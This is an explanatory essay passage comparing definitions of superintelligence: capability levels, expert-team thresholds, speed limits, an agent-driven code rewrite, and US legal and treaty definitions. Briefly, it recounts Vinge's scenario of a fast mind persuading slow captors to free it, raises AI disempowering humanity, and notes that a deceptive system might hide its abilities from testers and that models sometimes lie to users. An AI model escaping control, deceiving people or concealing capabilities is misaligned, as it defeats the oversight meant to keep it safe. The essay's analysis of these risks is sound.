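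Levels 4 and 5 are further apart than the percentiles suggest. In a profession of a million people, about 10,000 would still outperform a system exactly at the 99th percentile, but none would outperform a Level 5 system. A machine that only narrowly beat the best person at each task would still reach Level 5, which makes Level 5 closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to his AI++. Level 5 also does not require the machine to beat teams of people, whereas Genewein and colleagues' definition does.

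Morris and colleagues also expect a superhuman system to have abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. A machine with such an ability would automatically outperform every human at it.

The grid is less precise about breadth. A "general" system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, since nobody can train a machine in advance for every use. But Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without performing consistently at everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels instead. *Measuring Progress Toward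 AGI* (2026) addresses the missing task list by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. This would help testers place a system near human level but would not show how far above that level it was.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale with six levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything without AI. At the higher levels, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and an agent that acts with full autonomy. Greater ability makes the higher levels practical, but designers and users decide which level to use. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous system acts as people intend and consults them when appropriate, so the top level involves more than working without supervision.

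### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold than Level 5. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010, such as its textbooks. "Tens of thousands" means at least 10,000, so the minimum effort is:

10,000 experts × 10 years = 100,000 person-years

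Ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 200 million hours. A group of 50,000 would put in five times as many. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They add that an ASI would also finish sooner, which is a condition on speed rather than level of ability.

The comparison applies to each task separately. In medicine, the machine must outperform a group of at least 10,000 medical experts all working on one problem, and in contract law, a group of at least 10,000 lawyers doing the same. To reach the threshold, it must do this in virtually every field.

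METR does not count a task as longer when many people could share the work, so those 200 million hours are not directly comparable to its time horizons. Ten years of one expert's time, or 20,000 hours, is a fairer comparison. That is 500 times the 40 hours reported for the newest models. The real gap is probably larger, because the 40-hour figure is limited in breadth and reliability.

Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to the technology of 2010 so that the experts cannot win by first building a superintelligence. Experts in 2010 had the internet, search engines and excellent chess programs, but no large language models. The ten-year limit also seems too short for them to build a superintelligence, because the world's AI researchers started from the same technology and had not built one by 2020.

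A standard fixed at one date also becomes easier to beat over time. A laptop running a spreadsheet would now outperform a very large bookkeeping department from 1900. By 2040, a machine could beat experts equipped with 2010 tools and still add little to what experts in 2040 could do with their own tools.

Nobody can run the experiment, either. Long-unsolved research problems are the closest substitute, because the record shows what a field achieved on them without the machine. But the field probably had far fewer than 10,000 people, and nobody had coordinated them to work on that one problem.

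Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. A calculator already passes this test for multiplication, because a mathematician cannot improve its answers. An AI that drafts contracts fails if lawyers can still improve the drafts. They rejected the definition for two reasons. It could set the threshold much higher than the one they chose, since people may keep contributing for a long time if AI also makes them more capable. It also wrongly suggests that people would have no role, when they would still have to use the system to produce things they found worthwhile.

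Researchers can test the rejected definition on a small scale, which gives it one practical advantage over the chosen one. They can have a system attempt a set of tasks, first alone and then with experts, and measure the difference in performance. A large difference would show that the system falls short, but a difference of zero would be less informative because the experts might have been too few or might not have known how to help.

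### The AAI scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets numerical conditions that an auditor could check. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten properties, including generality, planning, memory, coordination and cost-effectiveness. It combines the ratings with a weighted geometric mean, which lowers the score of a system with uneven ratings. For example, two equally weighted ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. A zero on any property reduces the whole index to zero. The levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

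For AAI-5, testers sort tasks into families and compare the agent with an ensemble of experts in each family. They calculate a standardised margin:

m = (agent's mean quality − experts' mean quality) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the agent and the experts. In every family, the margin must reach a value that the testers publish in advance, such as 2.

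The formula measures how certain testers can be that the agent is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and s is 0.05. With 25 tasks, the denominator is 0.01, so the agent needs a lead of 0.02. With 2,500 tasks, the denominator is 0.001, and a lead of 0.002 is enough. Testers could therefore make a trivial lead count as "superhuman" by adding tasks. Bostrom's word "greatly" means a large difference, which no test of statistical significance can guarantee.

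The requirement to pass in every family is demanding in a different way, because a strong agent can fail in one by chance. An agent whose true lead is three times the denominator in each of 20 families would have a measured margin of 2 or above about 84% of the time in any one family. If the families are independent, it would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. More tasks per family would fix this, but would also shrink the lead the agent needs.

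AAI-5 has five further conditions. In most families, the agent's rate of self-improvement must not be slowing. It must also score at least 0.9 on coordination, on the accuracy of its probability estimates and, where applicable, on physical action. It must be cost-effective, it must keep finding and adopting new tools or revising itself successfully, and its overall index must be well above the AAI-4 level. A machine that outperformed humanity at everything would satisfy Bostrom's definition, but it would not reach AAI-5 if it never changed itself or was too expensive.

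Chojecki does not say how large an expert ensemble must be, and allows testers to use the best automated systems instead. An agent tested against those systems could fail because another machine was equally good, even if both were far better than any human. The scale also has no record of use on real systems, since Chojecki illustrates it with synthetic experiments.

### What each threshold would count

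The Legg-Hutter score ranks agents but sets no threshold for superintelligence. The other three proposals can be compared by applying them to hypothetical machines.

| Hypothetical machine | Morris and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues | Chojecki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at predicting protein shapes, useless otherwise | No | No | No |
| As good as a typical expert in every field | No | Between AGI and ASI | No |
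| Slightly better than the best individual in every field | Yes | No | Not on that evidence alone |
| Slightly better than a panel of experts in every task family, cheap, and steadily improving itself | Probably | No | Yes, if it meets the remaining conditions |
| Better and much faster than tens of thousands of experts in virtually every field, but never changes itself | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth row says "probably" because the best person in the world may not have been on the panel. All three proposals require superintelligence to be broad, so they exclude the protein specialist. They differ on the margin and on whether the definition should include properties such as cost and self-improvement.

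Genewein and colleagues come closest to Bostrom's wording, because only their threshold guarantees a large margin over any individual, but that threshold is also the hardest to test. Level 5 is easier to test, but a machine only barely ahead of humans could meet it. AAI-5 has the most explicit procedure, but several of its conditions concern economics or growth rather than how well a system thinks.

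### How the strongest current systems compare

Genewein and colleagues list some of the most striking results that AI systems had produced by late 2026, often at great expense. The mathematical results include a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The list also has a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Proposed proofs and candidate refutations can fail when checked.

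In computing, AI converted a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. Other systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the design of production chips.

These are very high levels of performance, and some of the mathematical results may be beyond what any individual had managed. But nearly all the listed results come from fields where a computer can check much of the work by verifying a proof, running a test or timing a calculation. The one clear exception is a system that generates and compares ideas for using existing drugs against other diseases. Those ideas have to be tested through laboratory and clinical work.

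Results elsewhere are much weaker, as METR's figures for computer use and Epoch AI's office trial showed. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI, which they define as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. By that assessment, current systems are at Level 5 for some narrow tasks but have not reached Level 2 as general systems.

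Composite scores show a similar pattern for older models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a framework that tests ten cognitive domains. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on it, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Such models did well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and poorly at speed and at storing long-term memories. Newer models may score much higher, but the framework's standard is a well-educated adult, so even 100% would indicate AGI, not superintelligence. If the ten domains count equally, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%.

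### What benchmarks can show about breadth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and a system can do well on one without having the general ability the benchmark was designed to measure. *Universal Intelligence* describes a machine that consists only of separate algorithms for standard IQ questions, such as number sequences and verbal analogies. Such a machine could get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else.

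Sampling helps only if the sample represents the full range of tasks. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from everything people care about, testers can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1% of all such tasks. Passing 300 tasks in mathematics and programming would not support that conclusion, however hard the tasks were. Test designers often prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Morris and colleagues suspect that complex, open-ended tasks would reflect real work better, although they are harder to turn into tests.

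A system can also do better on a test than in use. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an early image generator, could perform at the Expert level, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write prompts that got its best work. The gap Naam found at OpenAI and Google between benchmark horizons and workplace results is a more recent sign of the same problem.

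Benchmarks are even less suited to measuring a large margin over people, since a test cannot rank systems that answer every question correctly. Their human baselines also usually come from individual experts working for a few hours, or sometimes a small team. No benchmark has a baseline from 10,000 experts working for ten years on each question. A perfect score could therefore be consistent with Level 5 on the tasks tested without showing whether a system meets Genewein and colleagues' threshold.

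Failures are more informative than successes in judging how broad a system's abilities are. Morris and colleagues note that testers can show a system has not reached a given level of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but can show that it has reached the level only by inventing new tasks until any remaining failures are too specialised to matter in practice.

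## How much faster than people a superintelligence would have to be

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform the experts and to finish well before them. One of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence is a human mind that runs much faster, so for him speed alone can be enough. But "faster" can mean how quickly a mind thinks, how much work goes on at once, or how soon a project ends, and a machine can have one of these advantages without the others.

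### Ten thousand times human speed

In his definition of speed superintelligence, Bostrom says "much faster" means something like multiple orders of magnitude, so at least about a hundred times. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed provide 40,000 hours of thought, or 20 working years, and eight hours at a million times provide a little over 900 years without sleep.

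To such a mind, the outside world would seem very slow, because thinking faster would not speed up physical events. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup while the emulation runs at 10,000 times human speed. The cup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough for the emulation to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, which at that speed would seem like a little over an hour.) *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

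Multiples this large come from comparing computer parts with brain cells. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, at a billion switches a second it would still be 10,000 times faster than the neuron. This is the speed of one component, though, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. A computer with too few processors would have to simulate them in turn, and could end up slower than a person. The comparison makes a very fast mind physically plausible, but it does not predict how fast the first human-level machine would be.

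### Vinge's dog

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) calls this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity", but he does not consider it harmless. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every year the prisoner spent thinking, the captors would do about 32 seconds' worth of thinking. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led the captors to release them.

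"Strong superhumanity" would require more than faster thinking. Vinge asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, just as extra time would not help a chimpanzee follow a legal argument. Vinge thought that people pictured superintelligence too much like a fast human, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future.

Unlike a dog's mind, a human-level mind can build on its own results by writing down what it has found, checking it, and starting the next inquiry from there. People had much the same brains a thousand years ago, and medicine has advanced since then largely because new results built on earlier ones. Vinge allows that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The dog could not do the rewiring, but a human-level mind running as software could at least study its own design.

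This reply shows that speed could let a human-level mind learn far more than people know now, but not that it could learn everything. The last thousand years of progress involved many people, who corrected one another's mistakes and kept testing their ideas against the world. A single mind might hold on to an early mistake for the same thousand years. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, and at a million times human speed three weeks would be more than 57,000 years. Nobody knows whether there are also ideas that no human could understand in any length of time. For today's language models, whose weights stay fixed in use, the reply depends on how much they can gain from their own notes.

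### Why copies do not replace sequence

A developer who cannot make a model think faster can still run more copies of it. In their list of the advantages of digital minds, Genewein and colleagues distinguish between using more computing power to speed up sequential computation, which they call depth, and using it to add parallel computation, which they call breadth. The table compares depth and breadth on two imaginary jobs that would each take one person 1,000 hours. One is reviewing 1,000 unrelated contracts. The other is a mathematical derivation with 1,000 steps, each using the result of the previous step.

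| Who does the work | 1,000 separate contracts | 1,000 dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One mind, 10 times as fast | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 copies at human speed | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

More than ten copies will finish the contracts sooner than the fast mind. Extra copies don't speed up the derivation, because step 500 can't begin until step 499 is finished. Real work usually falls between the two. Copies can save time that one worker would have lost on wrong turns, by trying several approaches to a hard step at once or checking each other's answers, but the steps still have to be done in order.

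Even an easy task can be hard to divide among people. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. Organisations have the same limitation. A large shop can plan its security better than any of its employees could alone, but it reacts to the theft of a packet of chewing gum only as fast as the employee nearest the door.

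*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of this limit. It calls problems "inherently serial" if they need a long run of dependent steps that cannot be parallelised efficiently. Its examples include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making. The paper argues that current AI designs, which get much of their power from doing many calculations at once, face fundamental limits on such problems. Results of this kind usually rest on assumptions in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

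Experiments with teams of AI agents support the same conclusion, though they measure performance rather than speed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares teams with a single agent. Depending on the task and how the team worked, teams performed anywhere from 80.8% better, on financial reasoning that splits into parts, to 70.0% worse, on sequential planning. Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good, and errors spread further in teams without a central check. Adding agents can therefore make performance worse on some sequential work. The large number of agents in the Hugging Face break-in is evidence of breadth, but very little evidence of how fast any one of them could think.

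It is harder to say whether human science has the same problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. That would fit the idea that discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The commenter attributed the fall to a limit on how many papers a field can attend to, while others thought the easy discoveries had been made first. The figures come from a discussion thread, and no participant had data that could distinguish these explanations.

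### The tenfold condition

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to do the experts' tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". It would have to finish within one year what a group of at least 10,000 experts does in ten years.

A machine would need to think far more than ten times faster than a person to do this alone. The experts' 100,000 person-years come to 200 million working hours, and a year has 8,766 hours. A single mind as productive per hour as one expert would therefore have to run day and night at about 23,000 times human speed to finish in a year. A thousand copies could do it at about 23 times human speed if the work divided perfectly. A machine that thought better than the experts would need fewer hours, but nobody can say how many fewer.

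Both calculations assume that the whole project consists of thinking. Most projects also involve waiting for the outside world, such as for a culture to grow, a part to arrive or a committee to meet. The effect follows from Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of the original project that consists of waiting, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose the experts' project takes ten years and one of those years is waiting, so w is 0.1. If a machine thinks 10 times faster, the nine years of thinking shrink to 0.9 years, but the year of waiting remains. The project then takes 1.9 years, 5.3 times faster than the experts. If the machine thinks 100 times faster, the project takes 1.09 years, 9.2 times faster than the experts. No thinking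 speed can make the project 10 times faster, because the waiting alone takes the entire year that the condition allows.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

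With 5% waiting, a machine can just meet the condition by thinking 19 times faster than a person. Going from 100 to 10,000 times faster makes almost no difference in the lower rows, so the highest speeds Bostrom considers would add little to most laboratory work.

The w in the formula should count only the waiting that a very good planner could not avoid, because a superintelligence need not repeat the experts' project. It might get by with three experiments where they ran thirty, run all three at once, or replace one of them with a calculation. Vinge similarly argues that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads rather than in the world. But no planner can remove waiting that is part of the task itself. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, so a ten-year project that includes one can never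 be done more than twice as fast. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's means of acting on the world will matter greatly, as will legal and regulatory limits, but they do not apply this to their own condition.

As written, the tenfold condition can be met only on tasks where the unavoidable waiting is less than a tenth of the time experts would take. Pure mathematics qualifies, as do most programming, legal drafting and analysis of existing data. Long drug trials, breeding fruit trees and building a particle accelerator do not. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by its performance on virtually all tasks, so a strict reading would exclude every possible machine, however intelligent. It seems fairer to apply the factor of ten to the thinking in each task, not to the waiting. Their use of "say" also suggests that they meant the number loosely.

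### Half a million lines in eleven days

Faster-than-human work like that in METR's tests has also been done on a much larger scale. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days from the start until the new code passed all of Bun's tests and Sumner merged it. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once while one engineer monitored them and corrected their instructions. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

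Sumner, who created Bun, thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. On that estimate the agents were about 33 times faster, well past a factor of ten. But nobody measured the human time, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The comparison is also between 64 agents and three people. Three engineer-years, divided perfectly among 64 engineers, would come to about 17 days. This calculation is rough, because real engineers would lose a lot of time to coordination and the number of agents was not always 64, but it suggests that most of the advantage came from running many agents at once. The code was unusually easy to divide, because it consisted of 1,448 files that agents could translate separately. Even so, within minutes some agents ran commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work.

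Writing the code was a small part of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days and fixing some 1,600 compilation errors at about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time was spent running tests and fixing what failed. If the agents had translated everything instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days, making it only 1.2 times as fast.

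A release also required work beyond those 11 days. Bun's developers later found and fixed 19 faults that the conversion had introduced, and went through 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic was using the Rust version in one of its own products from 17 June. But when Willison (2026) checked on 19 July, 77 days after the work began, the latest full release of Bun was still the old version from May, and the Rust version was available only as a preview. The agents also had advantages that few projects offer: a working program to copy, and a set of tests with more than a million checks that did not depend on the language of the code.

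The Bun conversion is impressive for its size and for how little of the work people did, but machines have long done single jobs faster than people. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second is 60 billion times faster than someone who needs a minute for each. By 1993, according to Vinge, programs had taken over most of the drudgery in algebra and engineering design. None of these machines came close to superintelligence, because each was fast at only a narrow range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues accordingly add their factor of ten to a requirement for better-than-expert work in virtually every domain, so speed alone does not make a system an ASI.

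## Definitions of superintelligence in law and politics

In the autumn of 2026, American politicians began using "superintelligence" in contradictory ways. A presidential order of September 2026 applies the term "Super Intelligence" to an existing legal category that includes email spam filters. The best-known petition against superintelligence defines it by comparing machines with people, and no existing system clearly meets that definition. A bill in Congress combines this kind of comparison with an outcome, the ability to disempower humanity, and might cover today's chatbots.

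### A new label for artificial intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Section 3 defines the new terms as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order.

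That statute covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so under the order "Super Intelligence" includes spam filters that predict which messages are junk, streaming services that recommend films, and chess programs that decide on moves, regardless of how well they perform.

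The order's stated reasons concern far more capable systems. Section 1 describes the most advanced AI as helping Americans achieve "what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and nearly every other field. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump explained the new name at the United Nations by saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's unpopularity and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter controls. A name chosen to improve AI's image does not need to define a threshold of intelligence.

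Section 3 also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November 2026, 60 days, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in section 1. Even a faithful proposal might not describe superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because section 1 praises AI for helping people do previously impossible things, as microscopes also did, and does not require it to outperform anyone. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the order does not specify whether the White House will publish the proposal, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). There seem to have been no reports by 4 December that Kratsios had delivered or published it. The borrowed definition remains in force until Congress or the president replaces it.

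On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory" (Hindustan Times, *‘Accuracy in language’*). The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. The SEC does not seem to have proposed or issued such a rule by 4 December.

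The SEC used the term in the title of a statement by its chief accountant, "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", which Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reported on 3 December. There, "super intelligence" means office software that works under human supervision. *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports that the statement describes companies using the technology mainly for accounting research and document review, and holds their managers responsible for the accounts, whatever technology they buy. Sabah mentions no requirement for companies to use the new name.

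The order has little immediate effect on private companies because, as Arnold & Porter note, it places no obligations on them and has no penalties. However, Trump later called anyone who says "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". The new vocabulary also makes official documents harder to interpret. For example, on the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term in its title covers even spam filters, but its commitments on safety controls and audits apply only to frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

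### Comparison with people

The petition came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This is close to Bostrom's definition, with "significantly" instead of "greatly" and "essentially all" instead of "virtually all".

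"All humans" is more specific than Bostrom's "humans" because it rules out the median person as the standard. But it could mean that the machine must outperform each person individually or everyone working together. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute, told CBS News that AI "smarter than all of humanity together" would certainly count, but he did not say that a system had to be that capable to qualify.

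Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a lower threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Under the definition in the sponsors' summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it meets either of two clauses.

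According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the comparison clause covers systems with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". A machine that only equalled people would qualify, and "a broad range" is much less than "essentially all". This threshold is closer to most definitions of AGI than to any definition of superintelligence in the research literature, and it may be lower than the threshold in some definitions of AGI.

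Whether the comparison clause covers existing chatbots depends on what "human" and "broad" mean. If the standard is a median adult, a lawyer could argue that current systems already match people across a broad range of tasks, citing translation, programming, mathematics and legal drafting. An opposing lawyer could cite Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans".

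Roll Call described the bill as a ban on AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", leaving out the word "match". An AI exactly at human level would therefore be legal under Roll Call's wording but banned under the sponsors' summary.

The comparison clause also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. Without this wording, a developer could avoid the definition by selling a model as a harmless chatbot and leaving customers to add the tools that make it an agent. But a change that is easy for a large AI company may be impossible for a hobbyist, and the summary does not specify whose abilities count.

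### Definition by outcome

The bill's disempowerment clause applies to AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It does not mention breadth of ability, so it could cover a system that is highly skilled in a few dangerous fields but fails at most other mental work. Bostrom's definition excludes such a system.

Whether a system meets this clause also depends on the world around it. A model might be able to disempower humanity while power grids and laboratories are badly protected, then stop being a superintelligence once people protect them better, even though the model itself had not changed. A machine that outthought everyone but had no way to act on the world might be able to plan a takeover but not carry it out.

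Sanders and Casar include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" among the ways to disempower humanity. "Undermining" could cover much less than a takeover. A system that produced persuasive false reports about an election might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The introduction describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". But the main danger the agreement addresses is AI "capable enough to permanently disempower humanity". According to the paper, such disempowerment would plausibly lead to extinction.

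Defining superintelligence by its outcome lets a ban specify the harm that legislators want to prevent, but nobody can safely test for that outcome. A definition based on comparison with human ability could prohibit a machine that harmlessly answers questions better than any expert, while permitting a narrow machine that is extremely dangerous.

### What officials could check in advance

A ban on creating superintelligence has to work before one exists, so officials need something they can check beforehand. The table compares the definitions with the limits on AI training in the draft agreement.

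| Rule or definition | Kind | What people could check beforehand | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Label | Almost everything, from a description of the software | Federal agencies; Congress could change the definition |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Comparison | Results from earlier systems | The definition names nobody |
| Sanders–Casar comparison clause | Comparison | Results from earlier systems | Presumably the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, subject to the courts |
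| Sanders–Casar disempowerment clause | Outcome | Some of the skills a takeover would need | Presumably the same department and courts |
| Training limits in the draft agreement | Precursor activity | The number of chips and the planned amount of computation | Authorities of a coalition led by the United States and China |

The order is easy to apply because it sets no performance threshold. An official needs to know only what kind of task the software does.

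Comparisons are harder to apply because testers cannot examine a model before it is trained. They can extrapolate from earlier models, but the results are uncertain because models' abilities are uneven. If the finished model is superintelligent, the developer has broken the ban before anyone can test it. The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Those conditions determine when the ban should end but don't include a procedure for deciding whether a particular system is superintelligent.

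The disempowerment clause has no safe test, because a complete test would be an attempt to disempower humanity. Testers could measure separate skills, such as deception or weapons design, but they would need a theory of how those skills combine. A poor result would not prove that a system lacks the ability, because a system good enough at deception might hide it.

The bill therefore relies on more than its definition. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Testers can look for all of these in systems that are far from superintelligent.

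Systems already on sale might have precursors to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues observe that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts, so a literal ban on the ability to deceive could apply to ordinary chatbots. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the list of precursors would need to be carefully limited for that to be true. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach".

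### Why the draft agreement acts earlier

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to limit computation, which inspectors can measure before a model exists. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

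The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips do 1.6 × 10^16. They would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the prohibited one. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a modest training run without being monitored, but it would be very slow at training a frontier model.

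Waiting for superintelligence before acting might be an irreversible mistake, because officials who correctly classify a system that can already disempower humanity may no longer be able to stop it. Another reason to act earlier is that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues think that setting the training limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low, so they choose a low one.

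They also expect that AI able to automate AI research could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A rule that took effect only once superintelligence existed might leave no time to negotiate an agreement, locate the world's chips and send inspectors. The draft therefore aims to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI capable of that research. It also restricts some research on algorithms, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation.

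Inspectors can count the chips used to train an AI model, even though they cannot observe its intelligence directly. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Nuclear inspectors similarly monitor enriched uranium instead of waiting for a bomb. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs, whereas physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs.

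These limits also cover systems far below superintelligence. According to the draft, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Those amounts are four and five times the prohibited level, but neither model comes close to outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Training computation also doesn't measure the breadth of a model's abilities, so unless the parties made exceptions, the limit could block a large model built for one medical purpose.

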